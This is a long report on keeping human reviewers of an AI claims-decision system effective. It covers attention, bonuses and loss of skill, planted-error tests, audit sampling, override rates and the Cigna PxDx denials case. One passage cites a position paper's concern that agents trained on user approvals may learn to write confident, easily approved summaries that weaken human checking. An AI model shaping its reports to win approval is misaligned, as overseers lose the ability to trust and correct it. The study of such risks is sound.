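The model leaves out false overrides, but a reviewer who hopes for a €40 bonus may start changing doubtful decisions that were right. If the false-override rate on routed decisions rose from 1% to 2%, the office would lose about €2,600 a day, which is more than the scheme costs. The office could reduce this risk by including cases known to be correct and deducting part of the bonus when a reviewer wrongly changes one.

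People may not respond to money as precisely as the model assumes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but target frequency still had a stronger effect than reward. A bonus may therefore offset only part of the tendency to miss rare errors. The model also treats reviewers as identical, although they differ in skill.

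Nobody has yet shown that the full scheme works with real reviewers. Yin and colleagues tested it in simulations with survey and protein data, where it cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% and 70%, respectively. The simulated workers were set up to behave as the theory predicts, so the simulations didn't test whether people would. Human experiments that used planted targets but weren't based on this theory have been less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over screening by two people.

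### Rational neglect and misjudged ability

A reviewer who is neither tired nor biased may still stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The worker weighs the personal benefit of a correct result against the effort. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch, so checking brings less benefit but takes as much effort as before.

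Under the paper's illustrative values for benefits and costs, workers check much less as AI errors become rarer. A worker with a verification reliability of 1 and a task efficiency of 0.5 on the model's scales checks enough to catch about 58% of the AI's errors when it is wrong 35% of the time. At a 10% error rate, the worker catches about 21%, and below 6.25%, checking is no longer worthwhile.

Small differences between workers can also lead to very different behaviour. In the model, the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing. A slight change in the AI or in the worker's ability can switch the best choice from one to the other. Oversight might therefore fail suddenly among some of an organisation's staff while the average still looks acceptable. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ability to verify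 AI work matters more than the ability to do the work quickly, which is relevant to hiring reviewers.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, add the possibility that workers misjudge the AI. In their model, a worker divides limited time among projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly can safely spend less time on each project and complete more of them. A worker who overestimates the AI cuts that time too much, so over some range, improving the AI lowers total output. A worker who underestimates it still benefits as the AI improves, but more slowly.

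Qi and Wang recommend addressing overestimation by correcting workers' beliefs. The claims office could tell reviewers how often the system is wrong on the cases they see. Telling them "The system is 96% accurate" would mislead them if the system is wrong on 14% of their cases. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers for part of the AI's cost so that they use it more selectively, but this makes little sense for reviewers who don't choose which AI outputs they receive.

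Both papers are theoretical. They show that ordinary incentives and mistaken beliefs can lead to neglect, but they don't measure how much of the neglect in real offices comes from these causes.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how many percentage points a remedy would have to add to the detection rate to cover its cost at the claims office, assuming that false overrides stay the same. Each percentage point is worth €420 a day.

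| Remedy | Evidence | Cost per day | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second pause after every five minutes of review | Helped in laboratory monitoring | €900 | 2.1 |
| One hour of practice per shift, with many errors and feedback | Similar bursts helped with rare targets but raised false alarms | €1,440 | 3.4 |
| Bonuses on planted errors | Theory and simulations | €1,460 | 3.5 |
| One extra minute per case | Forced slower answers did not help in the laboratory | €1,500 | 3.6 |
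| Own decision before seeing the AI's | Indirect | €21,000 | 50 |

Feedback has the best support. It reduced the decline in Mackworth's studies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of seven remedies for rare targets, and the only one that worked included feedback. People searched for long periods with rare targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with frequent targets and feedback. They found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. The kind of feedback matters, since showing people where they had looked did not improve their searches in the eye-movement study. The office should tell reviewers which errors they missed and which correct decisions they wrongly changed.

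Rotating to other work will probably help people who monitor a system for long periods, because even a short interruption helped in laboratory experiments. Rotation loses little working time if the other work is useful. But the experiments tested interruptions and rest, and switching from one stack of claims to another may provide neither. Rotation also doesn't give reviewers any new reason to doubt a system they trust.

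Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer directly targets over-reliance. In the EduPanel test, experts gave their own ratings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. When the AI's output contained a planted error, they revised 21% of their ratings, and 17% of those revisions went in the wrong direction, so the planted errors misled them in only about 4% of these ratings. The test had no comparison group that saw the AI's output first, so it doesn't show how much the order helped.

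The order is expensive because a claims handler needs 20 minutes to decide a claim alone and only six to check a decision. Even if detection rose from 50% to 100%, the office would only break even on the routed cases. It could limit the practice to the 500 decisions with the lowest confidence, at €5,250 a day, but detection on those would still have to rise by about 23 percentage points to break even.

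An explanation helps if it makes an error easier to find. Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve the results, and the bonus model shows why. If source references like those suggested for claim notes make checking half as burdensome for the reviewer, a bonus of 20 sustains the same effort as 40 did before. A fluent account of why the AI is right doesn't make errors easier to find, and it may make a wrong answer more convincing. Even with good evidence, reviewers can miss an error, like the programmers who misread signs of a defect.

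A maximum time per case makes thorough checking more burdensome for the reviewer, and if it doubles that burden, the bonus needed doubles to 80. A minimum time doesn't ensure thorough checking, because reviewers can wait without looking. The recruiters with the 75% AI took 50% longer than those without AI but were only three points more accurate, and the AI's advice may account for that gain.

Review is also cheaper when an AI's weaknesses are predictable. Knowledge at Wharton suggests choosing AI that is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. The claims office might prefer a system that handles routine claims almost perfectly but often fails on foreign documents over one that makes the same number of errors at random.

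Sometimes errors are too rare for any of these remedies to be worthwhile. If the claims system made a tenth as many errors everywhere, even its 500 least confident decisions would be wrong only 3% of the time, which is below the break-even chance of 4.9%. Reviewing those 500 would pay only if an average error cost more than about €315 instead of €150, assuming reviewers still caught 80% of errors. The expense of keeping people attentive therefore matters most for rare errors that do severe harm. For other rare errors, the office would do better to accept the decisions without review, unless the law requires a person to review them.

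## Preventing loss of skill and turnover among reviewers

Feedback and bonuses can make reviewers check more carefully, but reviewers also need the skill to recognise an error. A claims handler who spent ten years deciding claims knows what a forged repair bill looks like. After three years of checking an AI system's decisions, the same handler may be slower to spot one, and a colleague who joined after the system was introduced may never have learned how.

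The more work an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) called this an irony of automation. Improving the system makes the problem worse, because operators then step in less often.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only examinations done without such software at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

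*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. According to *The Institutional Window*, critics published letters disputing that AI caused the fall, and the study's paper now has a correction that restores an omitted variable, the reason for each colonoscopy. The number of procedures also nearly doubled during the study, and busier doctors might find fewer adenomas.

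A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
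|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times their odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. A modest loss would fit both studies, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely at the Norwegian clinics.

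The inexperienced doctors showed no clear lasting improvement either, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected one. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

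### People who are still learning

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library. They gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code without help, the skills a code reviewer needs. The paper also cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which school students solved more practice problems with an AI tutor that had no safeguards. After losing access to it, they scored below classmates who had never used it.

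Results from medical training are more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. The kind of help may also matter, because software that marks a polyp shows trainees what to look for but leaves them to carry out the examination, while having software write the code can take away the practice.

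### How much work people need to keep

Singh and colleagues also offer a formula for the amount of work that keeps a person's skill constant. It uses four quantities:

- h, the share of the work that passes through a person;
- π, the AI's failure rate;
- φ, how fast people learn from failures;
- γ, how fast they lose skill on work they leave to the AI.

A person who is less capable than the AI loses skill in proportion to γ(1 − h) and gains it in proportion to φπh. Both effects also depend on how far the person's ability falls short of the AI's, but that factor cancels out. Skill stays constant when

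φπh = γ(1 − h)

and therefore when

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If φ is 1 and γ is 0.1, people have to stay involved in 50% of the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The share rises because a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, while they keep losing skill on everything they leave to it.

*The Institutional Window* applies the formula to whole professions and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. It concludes that a radiology department would have to reserve about nine in ten cases for people to read first. These figures are illustrative because the author chose the values of φ and γ by judgement, and the rate of loss for radiology draws on the disputed Polish study.

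The definition of h matters just as much. Singh and colleagues count closer review as involvement, while under the radiology recommendation, only cases that a person works through first count. Claims reviewers see only the routed decisions, and 14% of those are wrong. With the same φ and γ, reviewers would have to stay involved in about 42% of the routed decisions. If a six-minute check counts, the office already meets this requirement. If only unaided decisions count, reviewers would have to decide 833 claims a day themselves. Each would take 14 minutes longer than a check, adding €8,750 a day.

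The model also assumes that people know when the AI has failed. Reviewers learn nothing from a wrong claim decision that nobody notices, which is another reason to give them feedback on missed errors.

The formula also does not show that keeping skill constant is worth the expense. In the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave involves them less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it will rarely need them. If the claims system broke down, the 32 reviewers on shift could decide only 768 of the day's 10,000 claims. Their skill is therefore useful mainly for checking decisions and handling urgent claims.

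### Practising on past and simulated failures

Training can avoid the formula's result because the organisation controls how many failures people practise on. The next table keeps φ at 1 and γ at 0.1. In the third column, simulated failures add ten percentage points to the share of failures in people's work. The last column uses a variant from *The Institutional Window* in which people also learn from checking correct outputs, here half as much as from failures.

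| AI's failure rate | Learning from real failures only | With simulated failures | With learning from correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| 4% | 71% | 42% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 17% |

With simulated failures, the required share never rises above 50%, however reliable the AI becomes. If reviewers learn only half as much from a simulated failure as from a real one, the limit is 67%. Past failures are probably more realistic, but they can't prepare reviewers for a kind of mistake the system has not yet made.

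The last column shows how strongly the original result depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* argues that people learn little from checking correct outputs, because an AI's suggestion can distort their judgement, but it calls the amount they learn this way the most valuable quantity to measure. An organisation shouldn't use the formula to set a practice quota until someone has measured that amount.

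### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more material than its user can follow, and its constant requests lead to approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken checking further.

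This position paper combines decades of research on automation with recent studies of AI users and programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, but adds no new data. Much of the recent evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to check the AI. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

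They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They also doubt that agents' abilities will stay stable long enough for people to adjust. The Norwegian trial gives reason for caution about the general claim, although its doctors still carried out every examination themselves, while users of an agent often don't do the work themselves.

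Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records would only partly solve the problem, because people need judgement to assess an explanation and no display can make up for an exhausting schedule. They recommend regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and planted errors. A reviewer who misses planted errors might get a break, different work or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results for other purposes. Reviewers may reasonably fear this if the same planted errors also determine their bonuses.

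### A budget for practice

It is cheapest for the claims office's reviewers to practise deciding without the AI on claims that need a reviewer anyway. An unaided decision costs €10.50 more than a check. The reviewer can then compare their decision with the AI's, and a colleague can settle any disagreement. If each of the 32 reviewers on shift did this twice a day, the office would need about 15 more hours of work a day, or nearly two extra reviewers.

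Training juniors costs more. Singh and colleagues mention employers that require staff to complete a minimum number of cases unaided before getting access to AI. They also mention Shell, where early-career employees frame a problem before using AI. Suppose new reviewers at the claims office first decide 300 claims without AI, at 30 minutes each, and a colleague checks every decision in place of the usual review. This adds €6,750 per recruit, or about 56 cents for each of the 12,000 reviews a recruit completes before leaving.

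| Measure | Cost per day | Percentage points of detection needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Two unaided decisions per reviewer on shift | €670 | 1.6 |
| Two hours a month on past and simulated failures for all 44 reviewers, plus two days to prepare them | €220 | 0.5 |
| 300 unaided claims for each new reviewer | €1,130 | 2.7 |

The whole programme costs about €2,000 a day. If reviewers lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors appeared to, their detection rate would fall from 80% to about 63% and the office would lose €7,100 a day. If the Norwegian result applied, practice would prevent no loss. Assuming practice prevents the whole loss, the programme is worth buying if the office thinks a decline like the Polish one is more than about 28% likely. The sessions on past and simulated failures are the easiest to justify, since they need to add only half a percentage point to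 the detection rate to cover their cost.

### Monotony and hard cases

Reviewers who dislike the work may check less carefully or leave. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors. As part of their normal job, the tutors read at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant each week and gave feedback on its behaviour. They found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom, but called the task boring and repetitive. One described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the job's meaning came from helping students.

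The tutors also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. It changed little, because the course used it only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions. At the same time, the researchers added software features that let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length, share interesting ones with colleagues, write to students and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors valued the choice and the contact with colleagues, but remained unsure that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't give reviewers a sense of impact when their feedback doesn't reach the system or the people it affects.

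The study had no comparison group, and five conversations a week is a light load. Someone who checks claims all day might find the monotony much harder to bear. The claims office could at least tell reviewers which of their corrections led to a change, such as when developers fix a form that caused 50 errors a day.

Letting reviewers choose their cases is riskier. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers. They found checking every answer frustrating, and one approach they preferred was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Claims reviewers with the same freedom might skip the doubtful cases that most need a person. The office could let them choose the order of their cases but require them to finish the whole set.

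Routing also gives reviewers almost only difficult claims. They could use ordinary claims for their unaided practice instead, to add variety and remind them what a normal claim looks like. The office would otherwise accept those claims without review, so each one costs the full €15, and the two daily practice claims cost about €290 a day more in total.

Content moderators face a more serious problem, because violent or abusive material can harm the people who watch it. AI filtering can increase their exposure even if their hours stay the same. Suppose a moderator watches 300 videos a day, 15 of them disturbing. If an AI system handles most of the harmless videos, so that half of the remaining ones are disturbing, a moderator who still watches 300 a day sees 150 disturbing videos. If the company limited each person to 50 of these a day, it would need three moderators to cover them, though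 each could spend the rest of the shift on other work.

### What turnover costs

The claims office is assumed to spend €6,000 recruiting and training each reviewer, who leaves after 12,000 reviews. At that rate, its team of 44 loses about 43 reviewers a year, and replacing them costs €1,000 a day. Lost accuracy could cost even more. If new reviewers catch only 60% of errors during their first 3,000 reviews, which make up a quarter of all reviews, the office's detection rate falls by five points, at a cost of €2,100 a day.

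If reviewers stayed twice as long, the office would save about €500 a day on recruitment, €1,050 on missed errors and €560 on unaided training for juniors. These savings equal about 18% of what it pays the 32 reviewers on shift, so a substantial pay rise or a more varied job could pay for itself if it kept reviewers that long. The estimate rests on assumptions about departures and newcomers' accuracy, which an organisation should replace with its own figures.

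Practice may help to keep staff. In the model by Singh and colleagues, workers who can change employers prefer jobs that build valuable skills, and firms compete by offering such jobs when standard salary bands prevent them from offering more money. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, so a firm may invest too little in practice if the chance to build skills does little to attract or keep them. Competition for staff can also shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. An office that shifts practice this way might keep its best reviewers but fail to train their successors, so it should reserve practice time for juniors.

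## Measuring whether the oversight works

In its plans, the claims office assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 1% of the right ones, but nobody has measured either figure. To measure them, the office has to compare its reviewers' decisions with the right answers.

### Whether adding a person helps

An AI system with human oversight should do better than the same system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07). Working together improved results when people were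 better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

The recruiters who did worse than their 85% accurate AI fit this pattern.

Newer experiments give a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, with a plausible range of −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, this gap puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

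Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, which an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to pay for oversight.

The 2026 averages should be treated with some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. People in the experiments did a task with AI, which is different from reviewing only doubtful cases. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is encouraging for routing, but the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

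People can also make the opposite mistake and follow an AI when it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The claims office can test its oversight by randomly sampling 500 decisions its reviewers have checked. Experienced staff decide each claim again without seeing what the AI system or the reviewer decided. If the office's assumptions are right, they will find that the system got 70 of the 500 wrong, and that reviewers corrected 56 of those but changed about four correct decisions to wrong ones. Review would then have cut wrong decisions from 70 to about 18. At 20 minutes per claim, the test costs €7,500.

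### Green's case against mandated oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that governments should not rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security that helps agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

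Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that having overseers can create an illusion of control, and that organisations may blame an individual overseer for failures that designers or managers caused. But they think better design and evaluation can reduce these problems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise sets conditions for effective oversight, requiring that overseers have self-control as well as information and the power to intervene.

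In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers with fewer readings, which is some evidence against the general claim that people can't work well with AI. But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI.

Green's critique is strongest against a rule that only requires a person to be present. It is weaker against an organisation that measures what its reviewers catch and changes its oversight programme when they catch too little, because his own proposal also depends on evidence that oversight works.

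### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports have long tested their security screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the machine then reveals that the threat was artificial. This lets the airport measure how often screeners catch objects that almost never appear in real bags, and it gives screeners immediate feedback.

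An office can do the same with planted errors, and can also base bonuses on them. Using them costs much less than deciding real cases again. To find 100 real errors among its routed decisions, the claims office would have to decide about 700 claims again, which would cost about €10,700. Having reviewers check 100 planted errors costs €450, plus the time to prepare the errors.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones:

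- Their mix should match the mix of real errors. Suppose 70% of the system's errors are misread documents, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 30% are misapplied policy terms, of which they catch 50%. The true detection rate is 78%, but a test with equal numbers of each would give 70%.
- A second expert should confirm that each planted decision is wrong and that the file contains enough evidence to show it.
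- Someone who doesn't know which errors are planted should try to separate them from real ones. If this person does better than chance, reviewers may be able to as well.

If reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of planted errors grows.

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible detection rate |
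|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 800 | 640 | 77% to 83% |

The number of errors to plant depends on the decision the office has to make. Reviewing the 2,000 routed decisions pays for itself as long as reviewers catch at least 28% of the errors, and even 50 planted errors would be enough to tell whether they do. But if the office wants to know whether longer breaks have raised detection from 76% to 80%, it needs about 1,700 planted errors before the change and 1,700 after it. At 40 a day, planting both sets takes 85 working days.

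Results for individual reviewers are much less reliable. If the office spreads 200 planted errors over 44 reviewers, each gets four or five. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors has a 26% chance of missing at least two out of five. A manager who disciplined everyone who missed two would therefore often punish good reviewers.

The office can measure false overrides, which planted errors don't measure, by rechecking the decisions that reviewers changed, since every false override is among them. Reviewers change about 241 of the 2,000 routed decisions a day, 17 of them wrongly. Rechecking 100 changed decisions would turn up about seven false overrides, compared with about one in 100 random routed decisions.

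### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

No test of reviewers can show what is wrong with the 8,000 decisions a day that never reach them. For those the office needs an audit sample, which is a random selection of unreviewed cases that people check afterwards. If p is the expected error rate and E is the acceptable margin, the number of cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

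The office expects 1.5% of these decisions to be wrong. To estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, it has to audit

n = 3.84 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.005² ≈ 2,270 cases

At €15 each, the audits would cost about €34,000. Over a quarter with 65 working days, the office would audit 35 cases a day for €525, which is modest compared with the €18,000 a day it loses to errors in these decisions.

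With a sample that small, the office would be slow to notice a change. The storm claims described earlier would raise the error rate among unreviewed decisions from 1.5% to 2.6%. With 35 audited cases a day, the office would find about nine errors in ten days instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. If it took all 35 from the storm claims, it would find three or four errors a day and would know within a week that something was wrong. The office should therefore sample each new kind of case separately.

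Measuring rare, severe errors requires far larger samples. If severe errors occur at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the office must audit about 30,000 cases and find no severe errors. That would cost €450,000, and finding even one severe error would mean auditing more cases.

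The office can review fewer claims if it knows where severe errors could happen. Suppose only 5% of unreviewed claims, those for urgent medical costs, could lead to severe harm. One severe error per 10,000 unreviewed claims would then mean one per 500 urgent claims, and the office could rule out a rate that high by checking 1,500 urgent claims and finding no severe errors. This works only if errors in the other 95% can't cause severe harm, so the office should also investigate complaints and appeals about those claims.

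### Getting the same precision from fewer cases

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, takes a random sample from each and weights the results by group size. The office can then audit more cases from groups where errors are common or results are least certain. Among the unreviewed decisions, the 1,000 in which the system is least confident have an error rate of 4%, and the other 7,000 have a rate of 1.1%. Sampling these two groups separately reduces the audit only slightly, from 2,270 cases to about 2,120.

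An AI reviewer can sort decisions into better groups for sampling. For €1,600, the office could have it judge 8,000 unreviewed decisions spread over the quarter. The office could then sample flagged and unflagged decisions separately.

Prediction-powered inference instead uses the same AI judgments to make a first estimate of the error rate. People then check a random sample, and the office corrects the estimate by the amount the AI reviewer was off on average in that sample. If the AI reviewer flags 3% of all decisions but flags one percentage point too many in the sample, the corrected estimate is 2%.

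The next table compares the methods for two AI reviewers. The weak one flags 50% of the errors and 2% of correct decisions. The strong one flags 80% of the errors and 0.2% of correct decisions.

| Method | Human-checked cases with the weak AI reviewer | With the strong AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,270 | 2,270 |
| Stratified by the AI reviewer's flags | 1,510 | 670 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 8,450 | 1,040 |

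Basic prediction-powered inference makes the estimate less precise with the weak AI reviewer, because the reviewer's many false flags add more uncertainty than they remove. Later versions of the method avoid most of this problem by giving unreliable predictions less weight. For the claims office, stratification is simpler and needs fewer cases with either AI reviewer. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when people have already checked a simple random sample and the office wants a more precise estimate from it.

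Both methods remain valid even if the AI reviewer misses the same errors as the claims system, because people also check a random sample of unflagged cases. An office that audited only flagged cases would never find those errors.

### Why override rates mislead

Organisations often track the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, because software records it automatically. The rate doesn't show whether the changes were right.

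| On the 2,000 routed decisions | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers perform as planned | 224 of 280 | 17 | 12% | 73 |
| Reviewers miss more and change more at random | 140 of 280 | 101 | 12% | 241 |
| The AI system makes half as many errors | 112 of 140 | 19 | 6.5% | 47 |
| Reviewers correct only 40% of errors | 112 of 280 | 17 | 6.5% | 185 |

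Reviewers can have an override rate of 12% whether they are doing well or achieving very little, and a fall to 6.5% can be the best result in the table or nearly the worst. Setting a target for overrides would make this problem worse, since a reviewer can meet it by changing decisions at random. A sudden change in the rate is still a useful reason to bring forward the next test.

Review times are informative mainly when very short. At 240 words a minute, a 480-word claim file takes two minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds can't have read it. A long review time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The office should count the impossibly fast reviews instead of relying on the average time. It should also record whether reviewers opened the documents and whether they approved cases one by one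 or in a batch.

### The Cigna case

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to find claims it could refuse. The system compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed off on the denial. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours if they had spent six minutes on each claim.

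A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, but nothing in the published account shows that Cigna measured how many of the denials were wrong.

Appeals would have been a poor substitute. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 20% of denials were wrong and patients with wrong denials were no more likely to appeal than others. Even if every justified appeal succeeded, Cigna would overturn only 1% of its denials. One patient, a doctor, appealed over a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

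Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. The system was also meant to speed up payment of correctly coded claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A simple mismatch of codes may take little time to confirm, but a doctor who sees only the codes can't notice a medical reason that appears only in the patient's record.

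Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main claim for benefits and removed three of the six named patients from the case. He let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue because, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. An organisation that promises human review may therefore have to show in court that the review was real.

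The court has not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named patients remained in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

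### Rules for changing the programme

Measurements are of little use if managers can explain away every bad result. The claims office should decide beforehand which results will lead it to widen the AI system's autonomy, add review or stop using the system. It could use these rules:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The error rate in a reviewed group is below the break-even chance of 4.9%, even at the upper end of the plausible range | Stop reviewing the group, but keep auditing it |
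| The error rate in an unreviewed group is probably above 4.9% | Send the group to reviewers |
| Detection on planted errors is clearly below 80% | Find out whether the cause is workload, attention or skill, and test a remedy |
| Detection is below 28% | Replace the review, because it costs more than it saves |
| Final errors or severe harm exceed the office's limit | Suspend the system for the affected claims |

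Suppose the office wants to stop reviewing a group of decisions after the system improves. An audit of 300 decisions finds nine errors, or 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6%, which is above the break-even chance, so the office has to keep reviewing. If it audits 500 and finds 15 errors, again 3%, the highest plausible rate falls to just under the break-even chance, and the office can let the system make these decisions without review.

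The office can add review on weaker evidence because that decision is easy to reverse. If 15 of the first 150 audited storm claims are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 16%. At a 10% error rate, reviewing 1,000 such claims a day would gain about €6,150 a day, provided the office can find another 100 hours of reviewers' time.

The rule for stopping the system needs to include a limit on harm, because cost alone would almost never justify stopping it. Having clerks decide all 10,000 claims would cost €150,000 a day in staff time, compared with about €38,000 for reviews and errors under routing. The limit might be a maximum error rate for each group of claimants, so that a serious problem in one group isn't missed because the average is good. Suspending the system only for the affected claims also makes the rule practical, since the 32 reviewers on shift could decide only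 768 claims a day by themselves.

If the office compares results with a limit every week, they will eventually cross it by chance, so the office should confirm the result with a fresh sample before giving the AI system more autonomy.

### Retesting after a model change

A new version of the AI system can make old measurements invalid, even if it is more accurate. It may make different kinds of errors, its confidence scores may mean something different, and reviewers may keep looking for the old version's mistakes.

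The office can compare two versions cheaply by running both on the same claims, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. Suppose that, out of a day's 10,000 claims, they disagree on whether to pay 300. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so people need to review only those 300 claims, which costs €4,500. If the new version is right on 180 and the old one on 120, the new version makes 60 fewer errors a day.

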